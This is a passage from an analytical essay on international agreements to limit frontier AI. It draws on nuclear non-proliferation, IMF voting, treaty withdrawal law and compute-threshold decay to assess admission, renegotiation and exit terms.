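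The states without nuclear weapons gained very little. An early draft had called on the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START, but even this request was gone by the last day, as was any mention of North Korea's nuclear programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, which are the three parts of the original bargain.

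Viet called a third failure to agree on a final document "disastrous for this regime". This may be too strong, because the treaty's obligations don't depend on such a document, and members at the conference still expressed general support for the treaty. Experts cited by Geo News thought it would continue with less legitimacy. Iran's complaint could do more lasting damage. The IAEA board's finding that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement weakens the complaint, but states accept inspectors partly because they hope this will keep them from being attacked. A state deciding whether to let inspectors into its data centres will remember that Iran was attacked.

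### Members with too few votes

China has had a similar problem inside the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the sum it pays in, which is supposed to reflect its weight in the world economy. In 2010, when China produced about 9% of the world's output, the members agreed to raise its share of the votes from 3.8% to 6.1%.

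The IMF's 2010 quota reform needed the approval of members with 85% of the votes. The United States had about 17%, so it could block the change alone, and Congress didn't approve it until December 2015. By the time the reform took effect the next month, China's share of world output had risen to almost 15%, and its voting share was still about two-fifths of its economic share, as it had been in 2010. In 2023 the IMF approved another increase in quotas, but it raised them all in proportion, so China's share of the votes stayed the same.

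While Congress was delaying, China proposed a development bank of its own. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members. The United States had discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. China has about 26% of the votes, and major decisions need 75%, so China can block them, as the United States can at the IMF.

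The AIIB is only a partial rival to the older institutions. It lends for roads, power lines and other infrastructure, so it competes more with the World Bank than with the IMF, and it financed many of its early projects jointly with the World Bank. China also stayed in the IMF. The US Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, warned in 2015 that delaying the IMF reform would drive other countries to look elsewhere. Congress approved the reform nine months after Britain announced that it would join the AIIB, but as part of a huge spending bill, so it is hard to tell how much the AIIB influenced the decision.

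In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), Phillip Lipscy argues that an institution adapts faster when its members have good alternatives to it. Any rich country can set up a fund for development aid, so the World Bank has competitors. Emergency lending works better when nearly every country belongs to the same pool, so the IMF has fewer competitors. The two institutions make a good comparison because they began with almost the same members and voting rules. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but it did not reach second place at the IMF until the early 1990s, when it tied with Germany.

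In *Imperfect Adaptation* (2016), Bernhard Zangl and colleagues compared the IMF with the World Trade Organization. They found that rising powers win concessions when they can credibly threaten to undermine an institution, but the concessions usually fall short of the change in power. WTO trade agreements need consensus, so Brazil and India could hold up a deal. They won a place in the small group that does the real negotiating, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada had dominated.

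These studies cover few institutions, and nobody thought that giving Brazil a few more votes would endanger another country's survival. If their conclusions carry over to AI, a club that controls the supply of chips has little reason to make room for a rising state, because outsiders have poor alternatives. If that state then learns to make its own advanced chips, its alternatives could improve very quickly, and the members would have to concede within a year or two what they had refused for a decade. The better the controls work, the later and larger the adjustment is likely to be, and Powell's condition implies that a large shift in one step is the hardest kind to bargain over.

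### Whether access can replace possession

An AI club could try to prevent this by giving outsiders a good deal from the start. The usual suggestion is to let them use a model on a member's servers through an application programming interface (API). Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a formal guarantee of shared benefits could persuade some weaker states to drop out of a race. They add that such states may also need security guarantees, since a country can grow richer through access and still fear falling behind its neighbours.

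India's experience with nuclear fuel gives outsiders some reason to be wary of depending on an AI club. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that barred such exports to countries without full inspections, and American shipments soon stopped. France took over as the supplier in 1982. A country that depended on an AI club would have no such replacement if all the members cut it off together.

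The IAEA has tried to reduce this fear with a reserve of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan. Since 2019, an eligible country that loses its supplier for political reasons has been able to buy from it. The AI equivalent would be a model on servers that no single member could switch off. It would need regular updates, however, because an AI model loses value over time, unlike stored uranium.

An offer of AI access may generously compensate a state for what it gives up at signing, yet become inadequate later even if the club keeps every promise. Suppose a government values advanced AI at 100, with 80 for its economy and 20 for its security. An API could provide most of the 80 but little of the 20, because few armies would send their war plans to a foreign server. If AI becomes more important in war and the government comes to value both uses equally, the same access covers at most half of what it wants.

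Governments outside the leading two seem to want AI capacity of their own, and API access to someone else's models is unlikely to satisfy them. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, judge that many developing countries put access to infrastructure, training data and computing resources ahead of regulation, and that middle powers have lost their appetite for strict rules because they worry about being shut out. This is the researchers' interpretation, but it agrees with what governments have said in public. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

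Middle powers can currently play the United States and China off against each other. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an American-led coalition called Pax Silica, which rests on shared interests in supply chains, while China strengthens its own institutions. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which looks like an attempt to repeat the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. An AI club run jointly by the two countries would weaken this competition for partners, so middle powers have a reason to oppose NPT+ even if it would make them safer.

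The Netherlands is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory those chips need. Chip controls would fail without the cooperation of these governments, so they can ask for much more in return than API access to AI models.

### Models that anyone can download

The club's offer is also worth less because an outsider that refuses to join can still use open-weight models for free. These are perhaps six months to a year behind the best closed models. Suppose the best closed model is worth 100 to the outsider and the best free one is worth 70. Access to the closed model then adds only 30, which the outsider has to weigh against the risk of depending on the club.

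A country with the second-best AI system can also win other countries' support by releasing its model for free. Countries that build on that model have less reason to care what the leader's regime offers them. Releasing a model strains a regime more than ordinary sales do, because a government can stop chip shipments but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

If all the leading developers were in member states, the club could end new releases, and the free models would gradually fall behind. Access would then become more valuable again, but the old models would still work. A model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack today can still do so in five years, although the targets may have better defences by then. Excluding outsiders would depend increasingly on limiting the chips they can use to run such models, which is harder than limiting the chips they need for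 training.

### Managing without everyone

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has replied to the objection that an AI agreement fails if some countries stay out. The team wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which is much stricter than NPT+ because the leading states would have to stop too. But countries that stay out pose the same problem, and probably a worse one, since they could overtake members that have stopped.

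MIRI argues that a coalition that controls chips doesn't need every country to join. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and three companies dominate the market for the memory they use. If the United States, China and their close partners joined, other countries could hardly produce competitive chips. The chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would gather their own chips in monitored centres so that outsiders couldn't use them remotely.

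The coalition would also attract members by giving them computing time for beneficial uses and having richer members help poorer ones with the costs. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions and bans on their AI services. If one of them moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with sanctions and could go on to cyberattacks and the seizure or destruction of hardware.

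The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a few researchers who moved abroad could take much dangerous knowledge with them, so the agreement would forbid members' citizens from helping banned projects anywhere and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. The team also warns that members might secretly move their own research to countries outside the agreement. Small countries might stay out to avoid the cost of monitoring, and their firms might lobby against joining because staying out would let them undercut firms that had to comply.

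Better algorithms could also let outsiders manage with fewer chips. MIRI thinks a country with little compute would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way. A country with a thousandth of the compute needed to train today's best models could match them in a little over six years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, or in just under four if it fell by a factor of 6. A halt should slow this down, because the agreement would restrict the research and outsiders would have fewer new ideas to copy. Matching today's models would also fall short of building superintelligence, so MIRI's estimate is reasonable if the research restrictions work.

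North Korea got the bomb despite sanctions, which MIRI cites, along with the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, as examples of how to deal with countries that seek dangerous technology. The NPT could survive this because a few extra nuclear states don't destroy the balance of power, whereas MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built without enough caution could kill everyone. If MIRI is right, stopping most attempts isn't enough. MIRI accepts that a halt without global coverage can't remove the risk entirely.

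Its reply works best against countries that have few chips and little prospect of making them. It covers China less fully, because it counts China among the founders. The coalition needs both leading countries, though it can manage without most others. If China stayed out, the coalition would face an outsider with its own chip industry and nuclear weapons, and destroying Chinese data centres could start the war that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

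### Who gets in, and how they vote

An AI club would need a rule for admitting new members, and existing institutions suggest several.

| Rule for admission | How a rising state gets in | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, as in the NPT | Only by amending the treaty | The list goes out of date |
| Invitation by consensus, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group | By persuading every member | One rival can block it |
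| Good conduct, as in the Financial Action Task Force | By passing an assessment | Members may go easy on friends |
| A set amount of compute | By building enough data centres | It rewards racing |

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has been the most successful of these regimes at admitting rising states. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it began in the G7 group of rich countries and now has 40 members. China joined in 2007 and India in 2010, after assessments of their financial controls. But membership doesn't give a country any dangerous technology, so the founders risked little by admitting others.

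Admitting states based on how much compute they have would keep membership in line with real power, which seems fair, but it would also give states a reason to build what the regime is trying to restrict. If a seat is worth $50 billion to a country that is $30 billion of chips short of the threshold, the country gains by buying the chips, even if it has no other use for them. The founders could raise the threshold, but then the next country would just have to build more to qualify.

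Countries could not rush to qualify as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT because the deadline, January 1967, had already passed when governments signed the treaty in 1968. An AI agreement could do the same by basing its list of recognized AI powers on the compute each country had before negotiations began. However, the list would start to go out of date immediately, and AI may change the ranking of states much faster than nuclear weapons did.

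Voting by compute gives existing members the same incentive. In a standard economic model of a contest, each competitor's share of a prize equals its share of the total spending. If control of the club is worth $100 billion and votes are proportional to chips, two equal members will spend a total of $50 billion to win votes, and five will spend $80 billion. Making votes proportional to the square root of each member's chips halves these totals, because a member then needs four times the chips to get twice the votes. Basing votes on population or on money contributed to inspections would remove the direct incentive to buy chips, but the strongest states might not accept votes so loosely tied to power.

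Vote shares can also be a misleading measure of influence. Suppose the United States has 45% of the votes in a club, China has 40% and a newcomer has 15%, and decisions need a simple majority. Any two of them can outvote the third, so the newcomer has as much formal influence as the United States. The two leaders would foresee this and probably insist on a veto each. Either could then block any later change to the voting rules, as the United States did for five years at the IMF.

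The club could let rising states vote on the norms of use, the terms of access and the choice of inspectors while only the original members held the most advanced systems. This would give rising states some influence without increasing the number of countries that could cause a disaster. India's case suggests that a state will accept less than full rank if the practical benefits are large enough. But the arrangement would satisfy rising states only as long as the original members accepted being outvoted, which they would be least likely to do when a decision affected their own security.

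## Terms for review, renegotiation and withdrawal

A member whose power has outgrown its role in an agreement, or that fears another member's growing power, can ask for new terms or leave. Most treaties have clauses on both. These clauses affect behaviour long before anyone uses them, because a government deciding whether to join will consider how easily it and its partners could leave.

### What easy exit gives and takes away

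An easy exit makes signing a treaty less risky. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer argues that it persuades more states to join and may let them agree on deeper commitments. Once the treaty is in force, though, members may leave, or threaten to, whenever the rules become inconvenient. Even loyal members do less to comply, because they can't count on the others staying. A government that dismantled its largest data centres under an AI agreement would be at a disadvantage if its rival withdrew a year later, so it might agree only to leave them idle.

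*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) disagrees with Helfer about depth. In its economic model, states should begin with less cooperation when exit is possible. Both could be right, since an exit clause may make an agreement possible and also give its members a reason to hold back.

Withdrawal is uncommon but hardly exceptional. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Some were bargaining moves, as when the United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s to force changes in them. It later rejoined both. A leading AI power could threaten to leave an AI agreement for the same purpose, and its threat would become more credible as its lead grew.

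Many treaties compromise by allowing exit but requiring long notice. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that the right to leave protects a state if its circumstances change, while the notice period makes it harder for a partner to leave for a quick advantage.

The exit terms a state wants also depend on how it expects its power to change. Timothy Meyer argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) that a state expecting to grow stronger loses more by joining an agreement that is hard to leave, so it will ask for easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. If the United States and China both expect to grow stronger, both will want easy exit, and they would most readily agree to the terms that make leaving easiest.

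### Fixed terms and what states learn from them

States can also limit how long an agreement lasts. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that most agreements in a random sample had an end date, including over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

Her explanation, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), is that states often don't know how an agreement will divide the gains until they have tried it. Suppose two states expect to share a gain of 100 equally, but after a few years they find that one of them is getting 70. If the agreement has no end date, the state getting 30 must accept this or break the agreement. If the agreement ends then, they can restore the equal split and sign a longer agreement. The more uncertain the division is, the more a cautious state values the chance to renegotiate. Renegotiation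 is worth less when other events affect the results so much that nobody can tell what the agreement itself did.

The NPT is her main example. Its members initially limited it to 25 years, with a conference at the end to decide whether to extend it, because some of them feared it would damage their nuclear industries or obstruct European integration. Those fears faded, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. States without nuclear weapons used that decision to obtain new promises on disarmament and on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They have had no comparable leverage since, which may be one reason they have gained so little at recent review conferences.

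An AI agreement would involve plenty of uncertainty of this kind, but governments would find it hard to learn from experience. If five years passed without a disaster, they could not easily tell whether the limits had prevented one or the danger had been smaller than they feared.

The model also leaves out shifts in power. *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), a reader's summary of the paper, notes that the states in the model renegotiate because of what they have learned, not because their bargaining power has changed. In the example, they return to an equal split because they are still equally strong. If one had become much stronger, it could use the renegotiation to demand 70. The weaker state would foresee this before signing, so a fixed term could make it less willing to join.

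Regular renegotiation may still help by dividing a large adjustment into the small steps that Powell's condition favours. It can do so only if power shifts gradually between meetings.

### How an escape clause works

Trade agreements often have an escape clause, which lets a member stay in the agreement while temporarily breaking a rule, provided it accepts a penalty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) used a formal model in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* to work out what the penalty should be.

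In each period, two governments choose whether to keep their trade barriers low. Either could gain an amount B by raising its barriers while the other keeps its own low. B changes unpredictably with pressure from domestic industry. If a government breaks the rules, the other stops cooperating for good. If it uses the escape clause, it gains B, loses an amount k, and returns to the agreement in the next period.

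Let K be the value of the future cooperation that a government would lose by breaking the rules. It then behaves as follows:

- If B is below k, it complies, because escaping costs more than it gains.
- If B is above k, and k is no more than K, it pays to escape and stays in the agreement.
- If B and k are both above K, it breaks the agreement, because paying the penalty would cost more than the future cooperation is worth.

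Suppose future cooperation is worth 20. Breaking the rules gains a government 2 in a normal year and 25 in a year of unusual pressure. Without an escape clause, it would comply in normal years and break the agreement in the first bad one. With an escape clause that costs 10, it gains 25 − 10 = 15 in the bad year and also keeps the 20, for a total of 35. If the clause costs only 1, the government uses it every year and the agreement achieves almost nothing. If it costs 30, the government won't pay, and the agreement ends in the first bad year as before. (K itself depends on how often the members use the clause, but this doesn't change the reasoning.)

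A government that uses an escape clause will accept the penalty without being forced, because continued cooperation is worth more to it than avoiding the penalty. The institution only has to tell the other members whether the government has accepted it. According to Rosendorff and Milner, both sides do at least as well with an escape clause as without one, provided the penalty is set at the right level.

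The model transfers poorly to a shift in power because it treats bad years as temporary. Each year's pressure is independent of the last, so a government that escapes the agreement's terms one year expects to want the agreement again in later years. A state that has pulled far ahead in AI may never want it again. If future cooperation is now worth only 5 to that state, it won't give up 10 to preserve it.

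Using an escape clause also has more lasting effects in an AI agreement than in a trade agreement. A government can lower a tariff again after a year, but it can't easily give up what it learned from training a prohibited model. Rosendorff and Milner observe that some arms control agreements, including the SALT agreements on strategic missiles, have no escape clause.

### The rules when a treaty is silent

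The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets default rules. The United States has not ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, and China joined in 1997.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no terms on ending or leaving, a state may withdraw under Article 56 only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least 12 months' notice.

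Omitting an exit clause doesn't stop a determined state from withdrawing. Helfer describes how Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and how the Soviet Union and its allies had earlier left the World Health Organization, although neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause. These states returned within a few years, and everyone agreed to treat their absence as a pause. An AI agreement probably could not recover as easily, because a state could do a lot of AI training while it was away.

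Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do under the treaty. A state can't rely on a change that resulted from its own breach. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as established customary law that states may invoke only in exceptional circumstances.

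A shift in power caused by AI would have trouble meeting these conditions. It would hardly be unforeseen, since governments would be negotiating largely because they expected AI to change the balance. It also might not transform their obligations, because a cap on training sets the same limit for a state that is ahead as for one that is behind, although complying may have become much harder for one of them.

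Finke thinks the most likely case for invoking Article 62 is one where a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. This is plausible because members may have accepted limits only on the assumption that nobody else could overtake them. But Article 62 requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and if a researcher can foresee this one in 2026, negotiators can too.

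A case about dams on the Danube suggests that flexible treaties make Article 62 even harder to use. Hungary agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build the dams but later tried to abandon the agreement, citing the end of communism, the project's poorer economics and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, partly because the agreement had provisions for adapting to new knowledge. By the same reasoning, regular reviews would make it harder for a dissatisfied member to leave an AI agreement under Article 62.

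Helfer (2005) quotes the view that no state had ever won a court case by invoking a fundamental change of circumstances, the doctrine set out in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That slightly overstates the doctrine's failure, because in 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia during its civil war. Courts would matter little to the leading AI powers anyway, since neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Article 62 would mainly affect how other governments judged a withdrawal.

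Helfer has a convincing explanation for why states so seldom invoke the doctrine, which is that most treaties let them leave without proving anything.

### "Extraordinary events" and North Korea

Arms control treaties usually require a member to give a reason for withdrawing. Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty requires the member to describe these events to the other members and the UN Security Council three months in advance, not six as Finke states. The ABM Treaty, START and the Biological Weapons Convention have similar clauses.

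The requirement that extraordinary events justify withdrawal is weaker than it sounds, because the departing state decides for itself whether they have occurred. A member can therefore cite a shift in power as such an event. The clause still makes a government explain its withdrawal in public, which may deter one that has no reason it could defend.

North Korea is the only state to have used Article X, the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It first announced its withdrawal in March 1993, while resisting the IAEA's demand for a special inspection, and suspended the announcement in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it said it was lifting the suspension and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution.

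Other governments disagreed about whether this was lawful. Some held that North Korea had to restart the three-month notice period. Some also questioned its stated reasons, and whether a state already violating the treaty could escape the consequences by leaving. NPT members have never settled the disagreement. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal, but it has not done so.

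The legal dispute over North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty matters less than it might seem because, as *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) explains, a state remains responsible for what it did before its withdrawal took effect. In practice, other governments had almost four years between the announcement and the nuclear test, but could not agree on a response that worked. An AI developer that already had chips and trained staff might leave them only months to respond. If an AI agreement also referred withdrawals to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

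### When the limits should loosen

Withdrawal clauses are for members that are unhappy with an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke also asks how an agreement should end if it succeeds. He assumes that China and NATO members have capped the compute used in any training run, and looks for a suitable relaxation condition, which would raise the cap once met.

Past treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early, and the terms vary a good deal. START allowed withdrawal on six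 months' notice. Members of the Paris agreement could not give notice in its first three years, and must wait a year after giving notice to leave. The prohibition treaty requires 12 months' notice, and a member at war stays bound until the war is over.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that it has been met. The other two are how much sovereignty a condition leaves to members and precedent, meaning whether it has worked in earlier treaties. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments will fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

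| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
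| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgement. A fixed time limit does poorly on accuracy because the date is unrelated to the danger. Companies that expect the limits to end can also spend the last year preparing to race. An absence of incidents is easy to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and the good behaviour of today's systems is weak evidence of how stronger ones will behave. If the limits ended only once a global AI project existed with a particular state as a member, that state could keep them in force by refusing to join.

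Preparedness, which includes technical safety and society's ability to cope with AI, gets the best rating for accuracy but is hard to define. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without finding a method that produced harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier test would have loosened its limits too soon.

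Finke therefore recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing its limits, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members can't agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. He compares this to the ozone treaties, in which the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states mainly to research and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. The AI agreement would instead set limits first and the conditions for lifting them later.

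Nobody knows how to write the test today, so deferring it is reasonable, but Finke can't rate this option on accuracy, the criterion he considers most important. The outcome depends on what the organisation produces and whether the members still want to agree after five years.

Expiry by default also favours whichever state would do best in an open race when the limits expire. Suppose keeping the limits is worth 10 to each of two states, while a race would be worth 12 to the leader and 3 to the other. If the limits expire by default, the leader can demand at least 2 more for renewing them. If they continue by default, the leader needs the other state's consent to end them. It would gain only 2 from a race and would have to compensate the other state for a loss of 7, so the limits would continue, provided the leader respected the consent rule.

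### Whether four months' notice is enough

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because it is the record time for building a frontier data centre. If an outsider had just acquired the chips and started to build, members would be free of the limits in time to stay ahead of it. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Allison Nau.

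The notice period is short enough only if detecting the construction and then waiting out the notice takes no longer than the construction itself. The months in the table start when the outsider begins to build or, if its chips are already running, when it decides to train.

| Outsider's position | Outsider can start training | Member can start if it notices at once | Member can start if it notices after two months |
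|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 12 months to build | Month 12 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
| Needs 4 months to build | Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
| Needs 2 months to build | Month 2 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
| Already has working chips | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 6 |

If an outsider matches the record construction speed, four months leaves members no time to notice the construction, confirm its purpose and decide to leave. Finke acknowledges that building could become faster. If the outsider already has the chips installed, perhaps to run existing models for its economy, it gets a head start of at least four months, which is more than half the average gap between the best Chinese and American models since 2023. The members might still know more about training, so a head start wouldn't necessarily put the outsider ahead.

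The notice period also has to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves, and four months may be too short for that. The departing state could use the time to prepare its data and software, then start training on the day its obligations ended. The others would each have to give their own notice and would stay bound for longer, so a member worried that another might leave would have a reason to withdraw first. The Washington Naval Treaty avoided this problem because one party's notice ended the treaty for all parties on the same date.

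A threat from outside an agreement calls for a short notice period and a threat from a departing member calls for a long one, so a single period can't serve both purposes well. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had a separate rule for outsiders. If a country not bound by its limits on smaller warships built enough to threaten a member, that member could exceed its own limit after telling the others how much it would add and why. The others could then expand in proportion. The naval treaty of 1936 had a similar clause, and in 1938 Britain, France and the United States used it to raise the size limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons because of Japan. An AI agreement could likewise let all its members raise their cap together when an outsider exceeds it, and keep a much longer notice period for leaving. This would preserve the agreement but might not restrain its members, since the naval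 limits did little to slow the arms race after 1938.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, and he cites the relative success of the Washington treaty. That treaty is a weak precedent for omitting the clause, because any party could end it after a fixed date, and Japan did.

### Changing the terms of MIRI's halt

In MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead want the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. According to Finke, their conditions for ending it include a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Time alone would not loosen the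 limits, so a state that wanted to race could not wait for them to expire.

The draft is much easier to amend than the NPT. An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council can admit other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The parties can also change the compute thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

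An agreement is easier to revise when fewer members hold vetoes. If each member with a veto has an independent 80% chance of supporting a necessary change, two members will pass it 64% of the time, and five only 33% of the time. But if only the United States and China held vetoes, every other country would be joining an agreement that those two could rewrite. The two could also deadlock when a shift in power made revision most urgent, because the leader could block tighter rules and the country behind could block looser ones.

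MIRI's plan would also deny states the freedom that usually makes withdrawal attractive, whatever its withdrawal clause allowed. A state that left Finke's agreement could train larger models, but one that left MIRI's halt would become an outsider, and the coalition intends to stop outsiders from building superintelligence, by force if necessary. This policy follows from MIRI's belief that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, but it would be hard to enforce against the United States or China, and governments that don't share the belief may refuse to sign an agreement they can't safely leave.

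### Signing before the leader is known

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to favour limits on a race more strongly while they are unsure who will win it, which is a reason to sign early. But uncertainty also makes states want flexible terms. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos tested this on a random sample of agreements and found that states use end dates more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk.

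The two effects can work against each other. Suppose two equal states expect a race in which the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. Each expects 50 on average, but a cautious government would prefer an agreement that gives the winner 60 and the loser 40. Once it is clear which state has won, that state can get 40 more by leaving. If it can leave freely, the loser never receives its 40, so the agreement is worth no more than the race.

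An end date has the same weakness if it falls after the leader has become clear. But a permanent agreement would be harder to negotiate. Rosendorff and Milner cite Fearon's argument that countries bargain longer and harder over terms they expect to last a long time. In AI, that delay could use up the time when nobody knows who will lead.

Governments could escape part of this dilemma by making an agreement's technical terms easier to revise than the terms that set each side's share. They are uncertain about how dangerous a given amount of compute is, which tests work and what inspections reveal, and they could all gain by revising the technical terms as they learn. Learning who will win, however, gives one side a reason to back out, so the terms that protect the loser should be the hardest to reopen. The two kinds of terms would be hard to separate in practice, because a higher compute limit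 helps whoever has the most chips, and a government can present a demand for advantage as a technical correction.

The Outer Space Treaty shows that states can keep an agreement they made before knowing which of them would come out ahead. In 1967, when either superpower might still have reached the Moon first, both agreed that no country could claim it. Americans landed two years later, and the United States has kept the promise, although the treaty allows any party to leave on a year's notice. But the winner of an AI race might give up a great deal by keeping such a promise, while owning the Moon would have brought the United States little in 1969.

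## Limits that change with the technology

The technical provision of an AI agreement that would most need regular revision is the compute threshold, the amount of compute above which training is monitored or forbidden. Proposals usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Inspectors can estimate the FLOP in a training run from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, whereas nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. But a threshold limits only the compute used to train a model, and developers keep getting better results from the same amount.

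### How a fixed threshold decays

If the compute needed for a result falls by a factor of r each year, a result that takes C today will take C/rᵗ after t years. If r is 3, the lowest of the common estimates, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after five years. If r is 6, it will take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| | Today | After five years at 3x | After five years at 6x |
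|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | About 12,000 | About 50 | 2 |
| Price of those chips | About $370 million | About $1.5 million | About $60,000 |

The table assumes Nvidia H100 chips at 2025 prices, running at their full rated speed. Chips run slower in real training, so a developer might need two or three times as many.

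Only rich states and large companies would buy the chips in the first column for a single project. Almost any government and many universities could afford those in the other two. They would still need people who knew the newer methods, so the number of states able to cross the line would grow more slowly than the prices suggest.

Detection gets harder too. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, so they might only just be able to detect today's project from outside. But fifty chips fit in an ordinary server room. To find them, a government would need sales records, reporting laws and informants, and other governments would have to trust that it was really looking.

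Both rates come from years in which researchers worked freely, and an agreement might slow progress. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3x a year. Members would have time to respond to steady progress, but a jump could make a threshold obsolete before anyone had proposed a new one.

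Finke points out that a cap on compute doesn't pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models below it. A fixed cap therefore becomes looser every year. If these improvements make training three times as efficient each year, members would have to cut the cap by two-thirds annually to keep the permitted level of ability constant.

### Detecting a violation in time

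Emery-Xu and colleagues ask five questions about any regime that relies on verification. How soon would the other states discover a violation? How long would the violator need for a breakout? Could the others stop it between discovery and breakout? Would the major powers be worse off than before if the regime collapsed? How could states get from the present situation to the regime?

The first three questions amount to whether other states can detect and stop a violation before the breakout is complete. Suppose a forbidden training run would take 12 months on chips that a state already has. If other states need four months to discover it and three to stop it, they have five months to spare. After one more year of progress at 3x a year, the same run takes four months and ends just as they discover it.

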